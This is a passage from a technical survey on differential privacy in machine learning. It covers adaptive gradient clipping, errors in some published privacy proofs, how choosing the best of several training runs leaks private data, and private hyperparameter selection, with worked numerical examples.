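This estimate also uses privacy budget, half as much as the noisy sum itself in the main comparison. That may be acceptable for a single sum, but repeating it at each of 10,000 training steps would use a lot of budget. Joseph and Kulesza did not try the method in DP-SGD, because a more accurate gradient sum does not always improve training.

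### Reusing what is already noisy

Other methods add no privacy loss because they adapt using only outputs that the run already produces. AdaCliP, which Pichapati and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps a running mean m and a scale b for each coordinate of the gradient, both computed from earlier noisy gradients. It replaces each gradient g with w = (g − m)/b, clips w to length 1, adds noise, and then reverses the transformation. Whatever m and b are, one record contributes a vector of length at most 1.

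Rescaling adds less noise to coordinates whose gradients vary little. AdaCliP sets each coordinate's scale to the square root of the product of its standard deviation and the sum of all the standard deviations. For two coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the scales are about 10.05 and 1.005. The total noise variance is then 102σ², compared with 200σ² for a single bound of C = 10. GeoClip, a 2025 extension, clips and adds noise in a transformed coordinate system instead of working coordinate by coordinate.

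AdaCliP uses its running averages only for clipping. *DP-MacAdam* (Tasnim, Sankar and Kosut, 2026) also uses them to update the parameters, as in Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each parameter. On CIFAR-10 this method reached 58.1% accuracy at ε = 5.88, against 57.0% for a private version of Adam with a fixed clipping bound. At ε = 0.66 it did worse than private Adam, at 48.5% against 49.9%. AdaCliP did badly on this task, and its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, at ε = 1.11.

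Joseph and Kulesza object that AdaCliP and GeoClip spend privacy budget on tracking these statistics and add new settings that people tune non-privately. DP-MacAdam spends no extra budget on its averages, because it computes them from noisy gradients that the accountant has already covered. The objection about new settings still applies, because DP-MacAdam has no clipping bound to tune but does have lower and upper limits on its variance estimates. The upper limit is 10⁻⁶ for handwritten digits and 1 for CIFAR-10.

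The model's weights can also guide the choice of C without using more of the privacy budget. The method in *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues from one layer's weights every 10 to 100 steps. It raises C when the fitted exponent is above 4 and lowers it when the exponent is below 4. The benefit over simpler methods is small. On CIFAR-10 at ε ≈ 8, the method scored 59.6% ± 0.6, while automatic clipping, which has no adaptive bound, scored 59.2%.

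### Quantities read without noise

A sound rule for C is not enough if another part of the update, such as the batch size, depends directly on the private data. When each example enters the batch independently, the number of examples drawn varies from step to step and depends on the private data. The update formula, as printed in *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism*, divides the noisy sum by this actual number, so in a large model an observer can recover the batch size from the noise level.

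Suppose the batch size is 101 and every gradient has length C. All of them point the same way except Alice's, which points the opposite way. The sum has length 101C without her gradient and 99C with it, a change of 2C, but the privacy accounting covers a change of only C. Andrew and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by the expected count. Wei, Li and colleagues warn that the actual count leaks, and their pseudocode takes the count from the noisy histogram.

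DP-MacAdam has a similar gap, though its clipping rule is safe. Tasnim and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as two datasets of equal size that differ in one entry, and they take the sensitivity of a batch average to be 1/B. But replacing a record can turn a vector of length 1 into its opposite, which moves the average by 2/B. By their own definition, the noise is half of what the accountant assumes. (A sensitivity of 1/B would be right for adding or removing one record, with independent draws and division by a fixed B.)

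The proof in *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a more serious error. The method keeps the overall bound C fixed but changes how much each layer of the network contributes to the clipped gradients. The layer weights depend partly on a public dataset, which is harmless, and partly on the average gradient norms in the current private batch, with no noise added. Meng, Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights do not weaken the privacy guarantee because each reweighted gradient still has length at most C.

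However, one record can change the weights for everyone. Suppose a two-layer network has C = 1 and 100 identical gradients, each with norm 0.6 in the first layer and 0.8 in the second. If both layers are rated equally vulnerable on the public dataset, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Adding a gradient with norm 0 in the first layer and 1,000 in the second changes the weights to 0.06 and 0.998, which changes all 100 existing gradients. The sum moves by 58, but the privacy guarantee is calculated for a change of at most 1. A clipping bound equal to the exact median fails in the same way. Adding noise to the layer averages would fix the problem but use some of the privacy budget.

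### Removing C altogether

Automatic clipping, which Bu and colleagues published in 2023, reads nothing from the data to set a bound. In the form that Meng and colleagues give, it replaces every gradient g by

$$\frac{g}{\|g\|+r},$$

where r is a small constant. The result is always shorter than 1, so the sensitivity of the sum is at most 1 and the usual accounting applies at no extra cost. The constant r keeps tiny gradients from counting as much as large ones. With r = 0.01, a gradient of length 1 becomes 0.99 long and one of length 0.01 becomes 0.5 long.

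The choice of C does not disappear, though. If C is so small that DP-SGD clips every gradient, each one ends up with length exactly C, and the update is

$$-\frac{\eta C}{L}\left(\sum_i\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)\right).$$

Only the product ηC matters, so halving C has the same effect as halving the learning rate η. Automatic clipping fixes C at 1, so of the two, only η has to be tuned.

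In a grid of DP-SGD runs that Wei, Li and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, accuracy stays between 53.3% and 54.2% as the clipping bound C ranges from 0.25 to 8, provided the learning rate η is adjusted to keep ηC = 0.02. With η fixed at 0.02, accuracy varies from 47.5% to 54.2% over the same range of C. A developer can therefore search over η alone instead of both settings, but that search still uses the private data unless η comes from public data or an automatic rule. With Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, a constant factor like C largely cancels.

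### The bias that remains

Clipping at a fixed quantile can lead training to the wrong answer, even with unlimited data and no noise. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (Shulgin and Richtárik, 2024) illustrates this with a mixture of two quadratic losses. For a numerical example, suppose a model with one parameter x should learn the average of a dataset in which 60% of the values are 0 and 40% are 10, so the correct answer is 4. The loss for a value v is ½(x − v)², and its gradient is x − v.

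At x = 4, 60% of the gradients are +4 and 40% are −6. They balance, so ordinary gradient descent stays there. But the median norm is 4, so median clipping shortens −6 to −4. The average is now 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8, and training moves x downwards. The same thing happens at every x between 0 and 4, so x ends up at 0, the median of the data, instead of 4, the mean. Automatic clipping with r = 0 also leads to the median here, because the gradients become +1 and −1.

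Shulgin and Richtárik prove a general bound on how close training comes to a point where the gradient vanishes. For gradients of bounded variance, the bound contains a term proportional to 1 − γ that neither more steps nor a smaller learning rate removes. A fixed C produces a similar term. They address this by raising the quantile towards 1 as training proceeds, with 1 − γ shrinking like t^(−1/3) and the learning rate like t^(−2/3). But a higher quantile means a larger C, and so more noise. For the private version, they also assume that the exact quantile is known at every step, so their analysis does not cover the noisy estimate that a private run would have to use.

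### Settings that stay free

| Method | Source of the bound | Extra privacy cost | Still to be chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile clipping | Noisy count of unclipped updates | 0.5% more noise (z = 1, 100 participants) | γ, η_C, σ_b, starting bound |
| DC-SGD | Noisy histogram of norms | 2% more noise (σ = 1) | σ_H, bins, starting bound; percentile in one version |
| AdaCliP, DP-MacAdam | Earlier noisy gradients | None | Limits on the variance, averaging rates |
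| Control from weights | Noisy weights | None | Target exponent, strength and frequency of changes, starting bound |
| Joseph and Kulesza | Noisy comparisons with a threshold | A separate budget | Candidate bounds, size of that budget |
| Automatic clipping | None | None | r, and a learning rate that absorbs C |

All the methods also need a learning rate, a noise level and a number of steps.

Some of these settings hardly matter. Andrew and colleagues start the clipping bound C at 0.1 on every task, because a bound that is too low grows tenfold in about 25 rounds, while one that is too high can add too much noise early in training. On the Stack Overflow regression task, where the norms lie between 16 and 135, C takes at least 50 of the 1,500 rounds to reach that range. Wei, Li and colleagues found, however, that the target quantile has a large effect on accuracy and that its best value differs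 between datasets.

If a developer keeps the defaults, all of these settings are constants and the stated ε holds, provided the rest of the update is sound. Andrew and colleagues suggest that tuning the quantile may still be worthwhile on some problems. They got good results by trying only five quantiles, even though the norms across their six tasks differed by a factor of about 600. They recommend tuning learning rates and noise levels on non-private data that resembles the private data. A developer who tries all five quantiles on the private data trains five models on it, and the ε of the best model does not account for the other four.

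## How choosing the best of several training runs leaks data

A developer who tries several settings on the private data usually follows one of two procedures. In procedure (a), the developer tunes with non-private training, then trains once with DP at the best settings and reports the ε of that run. In procedure (b), every trial run is DP, and the developer releases the best model and reports the ε of a single run. Papernot and Steinke call procedure (a) common practice, and Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, say the same of procedure (b). In both cases the reported ε is too small to cover the release. With m runs, procedure (b) can understate ε by a factor of up to m, while the understatement in procedure (a) has no such limit.

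### Eight outliers that change a setting

Papernot and Steinke illustrate procedure (a) with a support vector machine, a classifier that here separates two groups of points with a straight line. They draw 40 points from two clusters whose centres are about 6 units apart. Training minimises

$$\|w\|^2+\alpha\max\{0,\,1-y(w\cdot x+b)\},$$

where w and b define the line, x is a point and y is its label, +1 or −1. The regularisation weight α sets how heavily training penalises points that fall on the wrong side of the line or too close to it. On these 40 points, raising α only hurts accuracy. The experiment then adds eight outliers, which carry the label of one cluster but lie less than 2 units from the centre of the other. Now accuracy is best at an α of about 8, so anyone who sees that value can infer that the outliers were in the data.

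DP is a promise about one record, and this example changes eight. But if we add the outliers one at a time, at least one of the eight steps must change the chosen α, by the same argument as for the clipping bound. The published α then tells two neighbouring datasets apart with certainty. (This assumes that the search always gives the same answer on the same data.)

The example is artificial, as Papernot and Steinke say, and most records in most datasets would not change the choice. But a record doesn't have to be an outlier to change it. Suppose models trained at two learning rates each classify 900 of 1,000 private validation records correctly, and the developer breaks ties in favour of the lower rate. If Alice's record is added to the validation set and only the model with the higher rate classifies it correctly, the higher rate wins by 901 to 900, even if her record is ordinary.

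### Reading the learning rate off the weights

Even if a developer keeps the chosen settings secret and publishes only the model, observers may be able to infer something about the learning rate η from the weights. DP-SGD multiplies both the gradients and the noise by η, so how far the weights move from their starting values depends on η. Observers often know the starting values because many developers start from a public pretrained model.

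The effect is clearest in the embeddings of unused words, which can reveal η just as they reveal C. Only noise moves these embeddings, so doubling η doubles the typical distance they move. Learning rates in a search often differ by a factor of two or more. At a factor of two, 10,000 such parameters provide about 3,200 nats of evidence on average about which rate was used, while the accountant's limit for the whole run in the earlier example was 1.26.

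For other parameters, the loss pulls the weights back towards its minimum. *Noise-Aware Differentially Private Variational Inference* (2024) models this with gradients that grow in proportion to the distance from the minimum. The variance of the accumulated noise then settles at a level roughly proportional to the learning rate η when η is small. Doubling η therefore increases the typical distance from the minimum by about 41%, which is still easy to detect across a million parameters. An observer who knows all the other records can also train models at each candidate rate and see which ones the released model resembles.

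Researchers have recovered training settings from non-private models. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) recovers regularisation weights, including those of support vector machines, for an attacker who knows the training data and the algorithm. The gradient of the training objective is zero at its minimum, which gives one equation per model parameter and usually only one unknown, the regularisation weight. For several regression methods, the relative error was below 10⁻⁴. The error grows in proportion to the model's distance from the exact minimum, so DP noise would make this attack less accurate. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) trained classifiers on the weights of 16,000 neural networks. Given a small run of consecutive weights, these classifiers could predict a good deal about how a network was trained.

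Procedure (a) therefore has no general finite ε at any useful δ. One record can change the learning rate, and the learning rate can be visible in the weights, but the ε of the final run assumes the same learning rate for two datasets that differ in that record. Adding noise to the final run does not help, because the learning rate was chosen from the data before any noise was added.

### Why the best of m runs is not one run

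In procedure (b), each run has its own guarantee of ε. Choosing the best model is post-processing of all m models, so by composition the total privacy loss is at most mε, provided the scores don't use private data without noise. The winning run's guarantee alone doesn't cover the choice, because the developer has to compare all m models to find the winner.

Liu and Talwar (2018) point out in *Private Selection from Private Candidates* that a developer who picks one of the m runs at random incurs a privacy loss of only ε. But the random pick has only about a 1 in m chance of being the best. Both rules may release the same model, but when the developer releases the best one, an observer also learns that none of the other runs scored higher, and those runs used Alice's record too.

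The factor of m can actually occur. In an example from Papernot and Steinke, each run gives either a good or a poor result, and a poor one is more likely when Alice's record is in the data. The probabilities are e^ε/(1 + e^ε) with her record and 1/(1 + e^ε) without it, so their ratio is e^ε and each run is ε-DP. The developer releases a poor result only if all m runs give one. The probability of that is the single-run probability raised to the power m, so the ratio becomes e^(mε). For ε = 0.5 and m = 20:

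| | Poor result with Alice | Poor result without Alice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 62% | 38% | 1.65 |
| Best of 20 runs | 0.0076% | 0.00000035% | 22,026 |

The last ratio is e^10, so the true ε is 10, while the developer reports 0.5.

However, a poor result after 20 runs occurs only about once in 13,000 searches, even when Alice is in the data. Otherwise the developer releases a good result, which reveals almost nothing because it is almost certain on both datasets. In this example the best of 20 runs leaks 0.0007 nats on average, compared with 0.12 for a single run, although its worst-case leak is much larger.

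### What allowing δ changes

Since δ permits rare failures, it can cover an event like this one. At δ = 10⁻⁴ it fully covers the poor result, so the best of 20 runs satisfies DP with ε = 0. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the poor result is too likely to be fully covered, and ε falls only from 10 to 9.86. With 25 or more runs, a poor result is rare enough for δ = 10⁻⁵ to cover it as well.

Procedure (b) is still unsafe, because in other examples the large ratio falls on events that δ cannot cover. Liu and Talwar describe a search with many candidates and one default setting whose score is fixed. Each other candidate has a small chance of beating the default, chosen so that the default wins the whole search with probability δ on one dataset. On the neighbouring dataset, each candidate's chance is lower by a factor of e^ε, so the default wins more often. For small ε, the search has an ε of about ln(1/δ) times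 that of one run. With ε = 0.5 per run and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact calculation gives an ε of about 4.5 for the search.

Papernot and Steinke change their example so that the revealing event is common. Suppose each of m = 20 runs gives a poor result with probability e^(−0.05), or 95%, on one dataset and e^(−0.55), or 58%, on its neighbour. A good result then has probability 4.9% or 42%, a ratio of 8.7, so a single run has ε = 2.16. The developer releases a poor result only if all 20 runs are poor, which has probability 37% on the first dataset and 0.0017% on the second. The ratio is again e^10, but no sensible δ is large enough to cover an event with probability 37%. The developer would report the single-run ε of 2.16, although the whole procedure has ε = 10.

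Releasing a middling model instead of the best one isn't enough to prevent the leak either. Liu and Talwar consider a developer who releases the median run. Suppose that each run produces model A with probability 55% on one dataset and 45% on the neighbouring dataset, and otherwise produces model B. One run then has ε = 0.2. But the median of 1,001 runs is A with probability 99.9% on the first dataset and 0.07% on the second, so the released model almost always reveals which dataset the developer used.

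Allowing δ does improve the general upper bound. With many runs, the total cost grows roughly with the square root of m, instead of with m. In the earlier example, a DP-SGD run with σ = 4 has an RDP cost of 0.0326λ and ε ≈ 1.26. For m such runs, let r = 0.0326m. The best conversion is then

$$\varepsilon=r+2\sqrt{r\ln(1/\delta)},$$

which gives 6.1 for 20 runs, where adding the ε's would give 25. This figure covers the release of all 20 models, so it certainly covers the release of the best one. A developer who releases only one model can do better by making the number of runs random.

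### Scores that use private records

The accounting for the m training runs also doesn't cover the data used to compare the models. If the developer scores every model on public data, the scoring is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. But validation records usually come from the same private source as the training records, and if the developer uses exact accuracy counts, one person's record can break a tie, as Alice's did.

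Mohapatra, Sasy and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection*, say that validation accuracy must be measured privately, but they add no noise to it in their experiments because the privacy loss from measuring it is small next to that from training. A count of correct answers has low sensitivity, so noise need not distort it much, but the guarantee still requires that noise. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) also leaves its hyperparameter sweep out of the stated guarantee, because the sweep would add the same privacy loss to every method compared. The published results therefore reveal information about the validation records, which, according to the paper, "would be unacceptable if applied to a real learning problem". Leaving out the sweep is a fair way to compare methods on benchmarks,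 but a hospital could not expect the same accuracy at the same ε.

By contrast, *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) chooses the learning rate with a private validation loss. It caps each record's loss at 5.0 before averaging, so with 1,000 validation records one person can change the average by at most about 0.005. Gradient clipping limits each record's influence in the same way. The cap itself must not be tuned on the private data.

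### Why the search has two dimensions

A developer could keep m small by tuning only the learning rate. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) describes this as common, with the same clipping bound C, and often the same batch size, used for every privacy level and model. This is a problem because the best learning rate depends on C.

Mohapatra and colleagues derive the relationship from a bound on the error of DP-SGD for convex losses. For a given noise multiplier and number of steps, the learning rate that minimises the bound is inversely proportional to C. The formula cannot replace the search because it also contains the distance from the starting point to the optimum, which depends on the private data.

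The best learning rate η is inversely proportional to the clipping norm C only while C is small enough to clip most gradients. In that range, fixing C does no harm as long as the search over η can find the right product ηC. If C is very small, the necessary learning rate may lie outside the range that the developer searches. Once C is larger than most gradient norms, raising it further adds noise without adding signal, and no learning rate can undo that.

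To test this, Mohapatra and colleagues trained a linear regression with ten parameters on a grid of 30 learning rates and 30 clipping bounds, from 0.0001 to 80. The best pairs lay along a diagonal, as the formula predicts. They report that some ordinary clipping bounds, such as C = 0.1 and C = 0.2, never reached the best loss at any learning rate, and conclude that neither setting can simply be fixed. This result supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because they count only the lowest 1% of losses as best. That is nine pairs on a full grid of 900, so at least 21 of the 30 clipping bounds would be excluded whatever the data. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Wei, Li and colleagues, accuracy hardly changed between C = 0.25 and C = 8 once the learning rate was adjusted to match.

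Morsbach, Reubold and Strufe (2024) provide broader evidence in *R+R*, where they trained models with 3,822 random combinations of learning rate, clipping bound, batch size and number of epochs (passes over the data), on six datasets with several architectures. Learning rate and clipping bound together explained about 60% of the variation in accuracy, including 10% to 13% from their interaction alone. Batch size and number of epochs explained less than 3% each. These shares depend partly on the ranges tested, because the learning rate and clipping bound could vary by a factor of a million and the number of epochs only by a factor of 20.

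Averaged over all combinations, η and C each did best between 0.5 and 1. On the image tasks, however, setting both in that range gave poor accuracy, while high values of one worked with low values of the other. The pattern was weaker on the text tasks, where the best pairs combined two fairly small values, so a rule that keeps ηC constant would have been less useful there.

A clipping bound C that worked at one privacy level may fail at another. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* finds that the best C rises as ε gets smaller, even though a larger C means more noise. Harder datasets and weaker pretrained models also change the best values.

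Searching over both the learning rate and the clipping bound multiplies the number of runs. With σ = 4 as before, trying six learning rates raises ε from 1.26 to 3.2. Trying each of them with six clipping bounds takes 36 runs and raises ε to 8.5. A search over the learning rate alone can still use a large part of the privacy budget. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* reserves half of its budget for this search and fixes all the other settings beforehand from the combined results of hyperparameter searches. It measures the budget in Gaussian DP, a version of DP in which the squares of the privacy parameters add up, so the final training run still gets 87% of the total.

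## Accounting for the hyperparameter search

A developer who wants an ε that covers tuning can make every trial run differentially private and compute the total privacy loss across all the runs. In the earlier example with σ = 4, ε is about 1.26 for one run, 1.8 for two, 2.2 for three and 6.1 for twenty. The developer can then do almost anything with the results, such as publish all twenty models or look at the first ten before choosing settings for the next ten. They only have to fix the number of runs in advance.

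The privacy budget must also cover the scores used to choose the best setting. In *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) account for these scores when tuning a linear classifier. They use Gaussian DP, in which the squared privacy parameters add up, and allocate half of the squared total to training and half to noisy scores. With ten settings and a total parameter of 1, each training run has a parameter of 0.22, and each score gets noise with a standard deviation of 4.5 times its sensitivity.

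### When composition is good enough

Mohapatra and colleagues compared composition with the best alternative they knew, a 2018 method by Liu and Talwar that makes the number of runs random. They used σ = 4, batches of 250 and 10,000 steps. At the smallest privacy loss possible with Liu and Talwar's method, composition allowed 14 runs on a dataset of 5,000 records and up to 175 runs on 100,000 records.

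The random method did badly because the theorem available for it needs a far smaller δ for each run to reach a reasonable final δ, and this raises each run's ε. Even a search with a single candidate had an ε 4.8 to 7.3 times that of an ordinary run. But on 5,000 records, increasing the expected number of runs from one to 1,000 raised the final ε only from 33 to 39. A theorem by Papernot and Steinke has since removed most of the initial increase in ε, and composition now gives a smaller ε only for searches of two or three runs.

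### Two older approaches

Abadi and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a search should use less of the privacy budget than the sum of its runs, since the developer cares only about the best one. They adapted a 2010 theorem by Gupta and colleagues. Suppose an ε-DP procedure reaches a target score with probability at least p. By the theorem, it can be converted into a second procedure that almost always comes close to the target and is (ε + 8ε′)-DP, however small p is. In a search, the first procedure picks one of N settings at random and trains with it, so p is at least 1/N if one setting reliably reaches the target. For a validation set of 10,000 records and ε′ = 0.5, Abadi and colleagues calculate that a developer can try 6,700 settings and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy, with ε = 4 for the validation set.

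This calculation leaves out the number of training runs. With a failure probability of 5%, the theorem's procedure needs

$$\left(\frac{N}{0.05\,\varepsilon'}\right)^2\ln\frac{N}{0.05\,\varepsilon'}$$

runs, which is about 900 billion for 6,700 settings and 130 million for 100. Abadi and colleagues tried at most a hundred settings and considered themselves well within the bound, but trying each setting once is not the procedure that the theorem covers. The theorem also assumes δ = 0, which DP-SGD does not satisfy.

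In 2013, Chaudhuri and Vinterbo gave the first improved bounds specifically for hyperparameter tuning. Papernot and Steinke point out that these bounds require the learning algorithm to be stable, which roughly means that changing one training record must not change the trained model's validation score by much. Stability is provable for some simple models but hard to establish for a neural network.

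### Private selection

Liu and Talwar's method needs no such property. It treats each training run as a black box and assumes only that the run is DP. In the form that Papernot and Steinke give it, the developer does the following:

1. Write down a finite list of settings and choose a probability distribution for the number of runs, K.
2. Draw K.
3. K times, pick a setting from the list at random (repeats are allowed), train with DP, and score the model.
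4. Release the best model, with its settings and score if desired, and nothing else.

Liu and Talwar proved that if every run is ε-DP with δ = 0 and the number of runs K follows a geometric distribution, the whole search is 3ε-DP. Papernot and Steinke extended this to the truncated negative binomial distributions, a family with a shape parameter η (unrelated to the learning rate), for which the search is (2 + η)ε-DP. The geometric distribution is the case η = 1, and the logarithmic distribution is the case η = 0, which lowers the bound to 2ε. None of these bounds depends on the average number of runs.

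### Why a random number of runs helps

In the earlier example with good and poor results at ε = 0.5 per run, the best of exactly 20 runs was poor 22,026 times as often with Alice's record as without it. If K is random with mean 20, the search sometimes stops after a run or two. Poor results are then much less rare, and the ratio stays small:

| Number of runs | Poor result with Alice | Poor result without Alice | Ratio |
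|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 62% | 38% | 1.65 |
| Exactly 20 | 0.0076% | 0.00000035% | 22,026 |
| Geometric, mean 20 | 7.6% | 2.9% | 2.6 |
| Logarithmic, mean 20 | 21% | 10% | 2.0 |

In the general proof for δ = 0, let p be the probability that one run produces some result y, and let b be the probability that one run produces a better result. Ignoring ties, the best of exactly m runs is y with probability m·p·(1 − b)^(m−1). The m factors that depend on the data can each change by at most a factor of e^ε between neighbouring datasets, so their product can change by at most a factor of e^(mε).

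Now suppose the developer stops after each run with probability γ, which makes K geometric. Summing over all values of K gives

$$\Pr[\text{release } y]=\frac{\gamma\,p}{\big(\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,b\big)^2}.$$

Only p and b depend on the data. The numerator changes by a factor of at most e^ε and the squared denominator by a factor of at most e^(2ε), for a total of 3ε. The denominator is raised to the first power for the logarithmic distribution, which gives 2ε, and to the power 1 + η for the general family, which gives (2 + η)ε.

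Negative values of η, which can go as low as −1, seem to bring the formula's privacy loss below 2ε, but they make for poor searches. At η = −½, more than half of all searches consist of a single run, however large the average number of runs. According to Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, Liu and Talwar showed that any tuning method of this kind that is even weakly useful must have a privacy loss of about 2ε.

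### The version for DP-SGD

DP-SGD has no finite ε at δ = 0, so it needs the theorem in its Rényi form. Let r(λ) be the RDP cost of one run at order λ. For a truncated negative binomial K, Papernot and Steinke prove that the RDP cost of the whole search is at most

$$r(\lambda)+(1+\eta)\Big(1-\frac1{\hat\lambda}\Big)r(\hat\lambda)+\frac{(1+\eta)\ln(1/\gamma)}{\hat\lambda}+\frac{\ln\mathbb E[K]}{\lambda-1}.$$

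The first term is the privacy loss of a single run, and the remaining terms are the loss added by the search. The developer can choose the second order, λ̂, to minimize the total. A larger search increases only the last two terms, which grow logarithmically.

K can also follow a Poisson distribution with mean μ, which stays closer to its average. The search then costs at most

$$r(\lambda)+\mu\hat\delta+\frac{\ln\mu}{\lambda-1},$$

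where each run must also be (ε̂, δ̂)-DP for some ε̂ with e^ε̂ ≤ 1 + 1/(λ − 1). A Poisson draw can be zero, in which case the developer releases a default that does not depend on the data.

### A worked case

Suppose each run is 0.1-zCDP, meaning that its RDP cost is at most 0.1λ at every order λ. (The letters stand for zero-concentrated DP.) A single Gaussian release with a noise multiplier of 2.24 has this cost. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the usual conversion gives

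$$0.1+2\sqrt{0.1\times13.82}=2.45$$

for one run. Ten composed runs are 1-zCDP and cost 1 + 2√13.82 = 8.43.

For a logarithmic K with mean 10, γ is 0.0269 and ln(1/γ) is 3.615. The best orders are λ = 13.7 and λ̂ = 6.01:

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One run at order λ | 0.1 × 13.7 | 1.37 |
| One run at order λ̂ | (1 − 1/6.01) × 0.601 | 0.50 |
| Spread of K | 3.615/6.01 | 0.60 |
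| Average number of runs | ln(10)/12.7 | 0.18 |
| Conversion to ε | 13.82/12.7 | 1.09 |
| **Total** | | **3.74** |

So the ε for the search is about 1.5 times that of a single run and less than half that of ten composed runs. A tighter conversion, also given by Papernot and Steinke, lowers the three values to 2.14 for one run, 3.45 for the search and 7.77 for ten composed runs, and the ratios between them stay nearly the same.

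Composing two runs gives a total privacy loss of 3.52, and composing three gives 4.37. Private selection with an average of 100 runs gives 4.32, slightly less than composing three runs, whereas composing 100 runs would give 33.5. In the DP-SGD example with σ = 4, a search averaging 20 runs gives about 2.1 instead of 6.1. That figure relies on the approximation that DP-SGD satisfies zCDP. In practice, a developer would put the accountant's values of r(λ) into the formula.

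### Choosing the distribution of K

Searches that average ten runs can differ widely in how many runs they usually make. The logarithmic distribution keeps privacy loss low partly by stopping early. With a mean of 10, about half of its searches stop after four runs or fewer. The next table uses the same 0.1-zCDP runs, and its third column shows the average quality of the released result as a percentile of single-run results.

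| K | Chance of just one run | Average percentile | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 100% | 50 | 2.45 |
| Logarithmic, mean 10 | 27% | 75 | 3.74 |
| Geometric, mean 10 | 10% | 83 | 4.36 |
| Poisson, mean 10 | 0.05% | 90 | 4.93 |
| Exactly 10, composed | 0% | 91 | 8.43 |

The Poisson figure of 4.93 uses a general conversion for δ̂. If each run amounts to a single Gaussian release, calculating δ̂ exactly lowers the figure to 4.1. Even at 4.93, the Poisson distribution is a good choice, because a logarithmic search would need about 2,200 runs on average to reach the 90th percentile, and its figure would then also be 4.93.

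The order changes when the developer wants to be nearly certain of success. Suppose one run in ten gives a good model, and the developer wants a 95% chance of releasing one. A fixed search needs 29 runs and has a total privacy loss of 15.6 by composition. A Poisson search needs 30 runs on average, with a privacy loss of about 9.4. A geometric search has a privacy loss of only 5.5 but needs 171 runs on average. A logarithmic search needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ runs on average, so lowering the bound from 3ε to 2ε has no practical use here.

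Papernot and Steinke tested the distributions by tuning the learning rate of a small network for handwritten digits, repeating each search 500 times. The Poisson distribution gave the best accuracy for a given ε. They recommend it for small budgets, and η = 0.5 when more budget is available and the result matters more. They call the differences between distributions relatively small, which is true for easy searches like theirs but not for the 95% target above.

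### What the theorem requires

The bound r(λ) has to hold for every setting on the list. Learning rates and clipping bounds meet this condition automatically, but the noise multiplier σ, the batch size and the number of steps change a run's privacy loss. Koskela and Kulkarni gave a way to tune these too in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (2023). The developer picks one target ε and δ, then finds the smallest σ that meets the target for each combination of batch size and number of steps. The RDP bounds of these combinations still differ at a given order, so the developer uses the largest one at each order as r(λ) in the theorem.

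Each draw from the list must also be independent of the results of earlier runs. If the best learning rate is the highest on the list and the developer adds higher ones, the extended search is a new computation with its own privacy loss. The same is true if the developer draws K = 1, dislikes the result and draws again.

Everything except the winner has to stay secret, including K. An observer who learns that K was 20 knows that the released model is the best of exactly 20 runs, so the guarantee for a random K no longer applies. Researchers often break this condition unintentionally by publishing the number of configurations they tried or a plot of accuracy against learning rate. An itemised computing bill could also reveal K. With plain composition, these details don't have to stay secret, because the total already covers the release of every run.

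### The privacy of the score

The theorem treats the model and its score together as the output of a run, so the bound on each run has to cover both. If the developer scores models on the training data, the privacy losses from training and scoring add up. The loss from scoring can be small. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the number of correct answers makes the score 0.005-zCDP. In the worked case, this raises the bound on each run from 0.1 to 0.105 and the bound on the search from 3.74 to 3.83. With 50,000 training records, the noise changes the measured accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points.

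Papernot and Steinke note that held-out records do not require splitting the budget, since they are "fresh" from a privacy perspective. This is correct for the training records, but private held-out records need their own guarantee, and an exact accuracy count does not provide one.

Adding noise to the number of correct validation answers is enough. Suppose the developer sets aside 1,000 of the private records for validation only, without looking at their contents when making the split. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.24 on the number of correct answers makes the score 0.1-zCDP for each validation record. Each run is still 0.1-zCDP overall, because a training record affects only the model while a validation record affects only the score. The search then has a privacy loss of 3.74 for everyone in the data. The noise shifts measured accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, which is too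 little to matter unless the best settings are almost tied.

Researchers mostly skip this step in published experiments. Koskela and Kulkarni assume the test data is public and also use it to pick the best model. They mention that a private test set would fit into the same budget, by the argument above.

### Tuning on part of the data

Koskela and Kulkarni reduce the privacy loss from private selection by running it on a random sample instead of the full dataset. Each record enters the sample with probability 0.1, so most records are never used in the search. The developer tunes on the sample, adapts the best settings to the full dataset and trains a final model. In one variant, the final run uses only the records outside the sample, so no record is used in both stages. In the other, it uses all records. The stated ε covers both the search and the final run.

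Koskela and Kulkarni multiply the learning rate by the ratio of the dataset sizes between the stages, and keep the clipping bound, noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps fixed. With ten times as many records, the expected batch is ten times as large, so the noise in the averaged gradient is a tenth as large. Multiplying the learning rate by ten restores the total noise in the weights to its level during tuning. With Adam, they found that leaving the learning rate unchanged worked better.

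Tests of the method used three image datasets and one of film reviews, with an average of 15 runs when tuning only the learning rate. At the same total ε, both variants reached higher accuracy than private selection on the full data and needed about a sixth of the gradient computations. The scaling rule is a heuristic. If it fails on a new dataset, the privacy guarantee still holds but the final model may be poor.

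### Searches that adapt

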